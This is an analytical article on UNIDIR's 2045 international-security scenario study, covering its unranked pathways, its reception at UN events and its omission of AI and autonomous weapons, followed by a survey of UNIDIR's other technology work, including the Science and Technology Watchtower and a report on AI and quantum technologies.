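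Two threats, the weakening of states and low trust between them, have no separate pathway, and Grand-Clément refers readers to the pathways for other threats. The gap matters most for trust, because she writes that the pathways need trust to succeed. Some ideas listed under arms build-up would help, including confidence-building measures and openness about military spending, but states that distrust one another may be unwilling to adopt them.

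### A list made for discussion

The list would have serious faults as a plan. Grand-Clément does not rank the pathways or estimate their costs, so a government with a small budget could not tell from it where to start. Many would take years or decades and need several actors to cooperate. She also warns that it may be difficult to know which pathway caused any improvement if several are under way at once.

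Grand-Clément states that the pathways are not recommendations, though she hopes others will later develop them into recommendations. As a next step, she suggests comparing the effort each pathway would need with its likely benefits. Leaving the pathways unranked is reasonable for an exercise meant to start a discussion. Diplomats normally speak for their governments, and an invented world lets them question assumptions without appearing to change their country's position. A ranked list from a UN institute might have ended that conversation early, because delegations would have argued about whose priorities came first.

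The bias towards UN insiders also matters less for this purpose, since they are among the people who would have to carry out many of the ideas. The absence of African state representatives from the questionnaire is still a problem, because a discussion about unequal power at the UN needs to include the states with the least power.

### Reception and use

UNIDIR began presenting the work before publication. UNIDIR's *Preparing for the Future of International Peace and Security* (2023) describes a side event in New York on 13 October 2023, where diplomats from Germany and Namibia and the head of the UN Futures Lab were among those invited to discuss the preliminary findings. The speakers at the Geneva launch in January 2024 included ambassadors from Jamaica and Germany and a foresight director from Singapore's defence ministry. UNIDIR hoped the launch would create interest in further talks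 before the Summit of the Future. The main report also has a Spanish edition, Grand-Clément's *Seguridad internacional en 2045* (2024).

The study's most prominent platform was "Imagining Peace in a Digital World", an event held on 21 September 2024 during the Action Days before the summit. UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) showed their video of three of the scenarios. According to UNODA's *Opportunities, risks and pathways to action for a more peaceful future* (2024), the former NATO deputy secretary-general Rose Gottemoeller then presented pathways in a video message. A panel followed with Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, an executive from the AI institute Mila and the technology entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. Institutional problems had dominated the workshops, but this event focused mainly on digital technology, and also covered climate change and the state of multilateralism.

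UNIDIR's review of 2024 mentions the event in connection with the Pact for the Future, the agreement that states adopted at the summit the next day (UNIDIR, 2025). The event can hardly have influenced a text adopted so soon afterwards. The study could have had some earlier influence, because UNIDIR contributed in 2023 to preparations for the summit, as its director told the UN General Assembly. But UNIDIR does not identify any part of the Pact that came from the study.

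The scenarios were used at least once more, when UNIDIR and UNODA organized another event with the same title in Geneva on 26 March 2025. Its themes included emerging technologies, climate change, trade and human rights. The programme in UNIDIR's *Imagining peace in a digital world* (2025) lists speakers from the UN human rights office, the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, so the scenarios were reaching people outside disarmament, as Grand-Clément had hoped.

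UNIDIR organized or co-organized all of these events, and some speakers had helped with the study. Gottemoeller, for instance, had helped host the first workshop and given an interview. The events show that UN offices found the scenarios useful for starting conversations, but the published accounts do not mention any government taking up a pathway as a result. Web searches, which did not cover news archives or scholarly databases, found no independent evaluation of the study.

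## AI and autonomous weapons in the study and in UNIDIR's technology research

AI was among the subjects the 2045 study started with, but no longer among them when the team wrote the scenarios. Three of the 73 original factors mentioned it. "Role of humans in conflict" covered how people's role in fighting would change as armed forces adopted uncrewed systems, AI and human-machine teams. "Malicious uses of emerging technologies" covered people gaining access to tools such as AI and misusing them. "Technological convergence" covered the effects of combining AI with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses, such as biotechnology. None of the final 20 factors mentioned AI, and neither list mentioned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

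Grand-Clément does not report how the three factors scored. She lists the 73 original factors and the final 20, but not the 31 that remained before the vote, so readers cannot tell whether the AI factors ranked low, lost the vote or disappeared when the team merged similar factors. The expert group had knowledge of the subject, since one member, Ioana Puscas, wrote a 2023 UNIDIR study of the risks that AI poses to international security.

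### A factor that began in outer space

Two of the final 20 factors deal with technology in general. "Impact of technological innovation" covers where innovation happens and whether rules keep up with it. "Technology governance and weaponization" is closer to arms control, but it started as "Future of space", a factor about rules and weapons in outer space. The team broadened it after feedback that it was too specific compared with the others.

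The team probably changed the factor after the experts had scored the projections for consistency. The story of A Modern Utopia, which the team wrote after the scoring, still describes rules on "the behaviour of both States and commercial actors", which closely follows the definition of the old space factor. If so, the experts judged how rules and weapons in space would fit with the other projections, and the team then applied their scores to all emerging technologies. Grand-Clément reports that individual experts re-scored some disputed pairs after the consistency workshop, but she does not link this to the change of factor. The change could matter because a combination of projections that makes sense for space weapons may not make sense for AI. Other states can observe the launches that put weapons in orbit, whereas AI is software that people can copy and that has many civilian uses.

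The factor's four projections differ in whether governments have agreed on new rules since the early 2020s and whether anyone has turned more emerging technologies into weapons. All four combinations appear in the five scenarios.

| Scenario | New rules | Further weaponization | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for Godot | No | Practically none | Concentrated in a few states |
| A Modern Utopia | Yes | No | Widely shared benefits |
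| Fragmented Fault Lines | Yes | Yes | Uneven between spheres |
| Paradise Lost | No | Yes | Benefits only a small elite |
| War and Peace | No | Yes | Stalled |

Fragmented Fault Lines is the most useful of these for people who negotiate treaties, because its governments, described as "precautionary yet prepared", agree on rules and develop the weapons anyway. Waiting for Godot is harder to believe. Its governments compete fiercely, attack each other's computer networks and have no new rules, yet they make almost no further moves to weaponize technology. The story's explanation is that most conflicts are within countries and rivalry between states rarely leads to open confrontation. But internal conflicts also create demand for weapons, and a government that expects cyberattacks has a reason to prepare its own.

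None of the five stories contains the words "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "autonomous weapons". They do name nuclear fusion, hydrogen, batteries and carbon capture. Weapons that use AI would count as "emerging technologies", but readers have to think of them themselves.

### AI in the main report

The main report covers AI more directly, mostly when discussing technology and private companies. One of its two technology threats (number 16 on the list) is the difficulty of regulating technology without preventing useful innovation. Workshop participants thought that new technology could improve access to food and water and help people adapt to climate change. They also wanted to keep it out of weapons that break international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war. Grand-Clément illustrates the difficulty with the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where governments still disagreed,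 and with the opposition to the European Union's AI Act.

The other technology threat (number 17) concerns access and control. Innovation is unevenly spread between and within countries, which could make governments less willing to cooperate on rules. Whoever controls a technology may also influence how others use it before, during and after a conflict.

Companies lead the development of AI, but Grand-Clément notes that they do not attend the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, while academics and civil society do. The UN's 2021–2025 working group on digital security did let accredited companies take part, though there was resistance over which ones could join and how much they could participate. Without companies present, diplomats may have to write rules for systems they do not fully understand. But a company that sells AI to armed forces may prefer weak rules, so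 its advice would need checking.

Discussion of AI at the UN is also fragmented. Grand-Clément suggests creating a working group on issues that cross the mandates of existing bodies, and drawing more on the work of organizations such as UNESCO and the Human Rights Council. This would address a gap, since a disarmament forum that can discuss an AI-guided weapon may have no mandate to discuss the civilian software behind it.

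The most concrete of the six technology pathways is to improve "anticipatory governance", which means preparing rules before a technology causes harm. It calls for regular horizon scanning, discussions with outside experts and clear criteria for when a technology merits formal talks among states. The criteria would be the most valuable part, because without them governments can keep dismissing talks as premature until it is too late to restrict the technology. But Grand-Clément does not propose any criteria, and governments that oppose talks on a weapon would probably also oppose criteria that triggered them.

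Another pathway is to hold discussions that do not need consensus or a final document. These would avoid the deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament but would bind nobody. A third is to improve export controls, including those on "intangible" transfers such as software and know-how, which are especially relevant to AI. The remaining ideas are regular discussions of technology in existing UN settings, help for states that lack expertise, and informal meetings to explain that regulation will not hamper peaceful innovation. The last idea assumes an answer to whether regulation hampers innovation, the question raised by the first threat. Some rules do slow useful work, and companies that oppose a law may understand it well.

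### The study and later events

The experts scored the factors at an unlucky time, in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the experts met the next day to discuss their most disputed scores. Grand-Clément later gave "virtual presence and the metaverse" as an example of a factor that events might push onto the shortlist. The methodology report came out more than a year after ChatGPT.

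The team's rule against improbable developments also made it hard to include a radical change in AI, because in 2022 many people would have considered AI that outperforms human experts improbable. War and Peace instead describes an "innovation stalemate".

Recent forecasts are very different. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. These forecasts may be wrong, but even if they are a decade too early, such AI would exist well before 2045. It would affect nearly every factor in the study, including the distribution of wealth, the power of companies and the intensity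 of conflict. None of the five scenarios helps a diplomat think about that world. A war or an economic crash could still halt research by 2045, so the War and Peace scenario remains possible, but the five scenarios should have included at least one in which AI advanced quickly.

The talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly. In May 2025 UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, named "machine warfare" as the first of three major trends in emerging technology, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA, 2025). He said that most drones were still remote-controlled but that momentum towards autonomy was growing, and that autonomy would be particularly concerning if machines came to select and attack targets themselves. The UN Secretary-General had proposed a treaty by 2026. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva on 21 November 2026 agreed only to start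 developing rules, the Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

This decision fits the study much better than the forecasts do. It has not yet produced new rules, so the outcome could still match any of the four projections. A strong text that the main military powers follow would resemble A Modern Utopia. If governments adopt a text but build the weapons anyway, the result would be closer to Fragmented Fault Lines. The second outcome is easy to imagine because the United States has proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and Russia has resisted binding rules.

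UNIDIR can reasonably defend leaving AI out of the study, because scenarios are not forecasts. The team chose broad wording that did not depend on any one technology, and a study focused on the AI systems of 2022 would now be out of date. The study also asked whether rules will come and whether they will work, and both questions are still open in Geneva.

But the defence covers only part of the problem. Scenarios are meant to make people consider things they would otherwise overlook, and the stories cannot do this for a subject they leave out. The broad wording also treats technology as something governments choose to put into weapons. One of the factors the team dropped, "Role of humans in conflict", was instead about how much of the fighting and decision-making people would still do. That issue is central to autonomous weapons, and rules against weaponization would resolve only part of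 it.

A later UN foresight exercise, on science, technology and the future of peace and security, also looks ahead to 2045. The Secretary-General asked his Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, whose members also serve as UNIDIR's trustees, to conduct it. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) calls 2045 the exercise's "guiding horizon" and lists the combination of emerging technologies with existing weapons among its main topics. The UN's centenary falls in 2045, so the shared date does not show that the Board's exercise grew out of UNIDIR's.

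### How UNIDIR studies technology

UNIDIR's other work on technology uses several methods, and most of it looks less far ahead than the 2045 study. The most similar work is that of the UNIDIR Futures Lab, which UNIDIR says conducts long-term research on global security and provides a space to experiment with ideas for future peace and new security arrangements. It is separate from the UN Futures Lab, which promotes foresight across the UN system and whose head was invited to discuss the 2045 study's early findings.

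The Innovations Dialogue is a yearly conference where specialists explain one area of technology to diplomats and others. It covered quantum technology in 2024 and neurotechnology, which records or influences activity in the nervous system, in 2025. UNIDIR's *Neurotechnologies and Their Implications for International Peace and Security* (2026) summarizes the 2025 conference. Military laboratories are studying ways to improve soldiers' thinking, senses and physical abilities, including direct links between brains and uncrewed systems. Such a conference can show which possibilities specialists take seriously, but not how likely armies are to adopt them.

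UNIDIR reports that the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, in 2025, drew more than 500 people to Geneva and another 6,000 online. UNIDIR also consulted governments in several regions before a summit on military AI in February 2026. At the summit, it launched a proposed framework for responsible behaviour by companies that develop AI for military use, and it planned a new programme of work on the framework for 2026. This work could give companies a role in setting standards even while they are absent from the formal talks on autonomous weapons. It also requires care over funding, because Microsoft, one of the largest AI companies, helps to pay for UNIDIR's technology programme.

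UNIDIR's main horizon-scanning project is the Science and Technology Watchtower, which the European Union agreed to support in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/529* (2025). The text, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, provides for a "continuous technology horizon-scanning function" to detect, screen and analyse important advances early. The project launched on 27 October 2025 and will run for three years, according to UNODA's *UNIDIR launches ‘Science and Technology Watchtower’ project*. Networks of experts assess developments in their own fields and look for trends across them. UNIDIR lists the three fields as conventional arms, weapons of mass destruction, and information and communications technologies.

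The experts' task is difficult, according to UNIDIR, because discoveries come quickly, political tensions obstruct cooperation across borders, and technologies with both peaceful and military uses are hard to judge. Scientists and policymakers also need time to learn to trust one another.

The project's early meetings show how a scan can lead to closer study. A roundtable in Brussels in March 2026, announced in UNIDIR's *Monitoring the frontiers of innovation* (2026), covered technology monitoring and the convergence of technologies, a theme among the 2045 study's 73 factors. In April a smaller meeting examined quantum technology and nuclear weapons. UNIDIR (2026) reported that participants thought quantum sensors, especially those that measure magnetic fields and gravity, were among the most relevant near-term developments.

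The Watchtower resembles the horizon scanning Grand-Clément called for but covers only part of her proposal. Experts can identify a technology and explain its risks, but governments still have to decide when to begin formal talks.

### How one report reaches its findings

Wenting He's UNIDIR report *Entangled Frontiers* (2026) examines how AI and quantum technologies could improve each other, and how armed forces might use the results. Quantum technologies use the behaviour of very small particles to calculate, measure or communicate in ways that ordinary devices cannot. The report draws on two webinars that UNIDIR held in November 2025 and on He's own desk research.

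The report often names the expert a chapter or section relies on. The part on quantum sensors comes mainly from a presentation by Stefan Leichenauer of the company SandboxAQ, and the part on quantum machine learning (the use of quantum computers to train or run AI) mainly from one by Caitlin Jones of the University of Edinburgh. The chapters on military uses and international security draw on a panel of three: Michal Krelina of the quantum security company QuDef, Taniel Yusef of the University of Cambridge and Elie Alhajjar of the research organization RAND.

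Wenting He then sorts the technologies by how close they are to practical use. She distinguishes four combinations of data and computing methods:

- Ordinary methods with ordinary data are what AI uses today.
- Ordinary methods with quantum data include AI that cleans up the signal from a quantum sensor.
- Quantum methods with ordinary data include experiments that use a quantum computer for one difficult step in training an AI model.
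- Quantum methods with quantum data are a long-term hope, because the necessary machines do not yet exist.

The two mixed combinations are beginning to emerge, but both require converting data from one form to the other, which is slow and expensive.

In the best quantum processors of one common type, an operation on two quantum bits fails between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the time. Useful work in chemistry would probably need a rate of about 0.0001 per cent, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times lower. AI can help by recognizing patterns in the errors. Quantum machine learning, which uses quantum computing for AI, has not yet beaten the best ordinary AI in any real-world demonstration. According to the report, it is not expected to replace ordinary AI.

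Quantum sensors are further along. A quantum magnetometer can measure tiny variations in the Earth's magnetic field, AI can filter out the noise, and a computer can match the result to a map of the field. An aircraft or submarine could then work out its position without satellite signals, which an enemy might jam. For this reason, according to the report, navigation is likely to be among the first military uses of quantum technology and AI together. Similar sensors could also help an enemy find submarines or stealth aircraft, so the advantage might not last. The report's conclusions are more tentative for cyber operations, where it is too early to tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, and for drone swarms, where research is only beginning.

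This method is good for separating what works now from what might work later, which the 2045 scenarios do not do. It also shows readers who made a judgement. But all five speakers reviewed drafts of the report, and the only other reviewers it lists are Grand-Clément and Persi Paoli, both UNIDIR colleagues. Speakers can catch misquotations and technical errors, but they are less likely to challenge their own views.

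The judgement about navigation systems, for example, is based on information from Leichenauer, whose company develops one. The systems are first described as "beginning to enter the commercial market", but a later section that refers back to this passage describes the technology as "already commercially available", which is a stronger claim. An independent reviewer might have asked how many systems are in use and how well they perform.

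The report recommends continued monitoring rather than proposing rules, because quantum technology is at an early stage and governments have hardly discussed it. It warns that the technology could make military AI even harder to predict and explain, and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for what the AI does.

### What connects the projects

Grand-Clément and Persi Paoli led the 2045 study and reviewed the quantum report. The Security and Technology Programme was involved in both, and all of the study's donors except the Czech Republic also supported the programme when it produced the quantum report.

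Shared staff and donors do not show that one project led to another. Wenting He places her report in the context of the Secretary-General's 2024 report on science and technology, the UN's international year of quantum science in 2025 and UNIDIR's own 2024 conference. UNIDIR's *“Science & Technology Watchtower” Project launch* justifies the Watchtower by citing a wider concern that technology is developing faster than the rules that govern it. That concern also appears in the 2045 study, but it could have led UNIDIR to horizon scanning without the study.

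UNIDIR's current strategy, the *Strategic framework 2026–2030*, gives foresight a more prominent place by including "strategic foresight" in the institute's mission, alongside research and advice. The strategy's three main areas of work are the governance of emerging technologies, arms control and disarmament, and conflict prevention. The strategy page does not mention the 2045 study or whether UNIDIR will update its scenarios.
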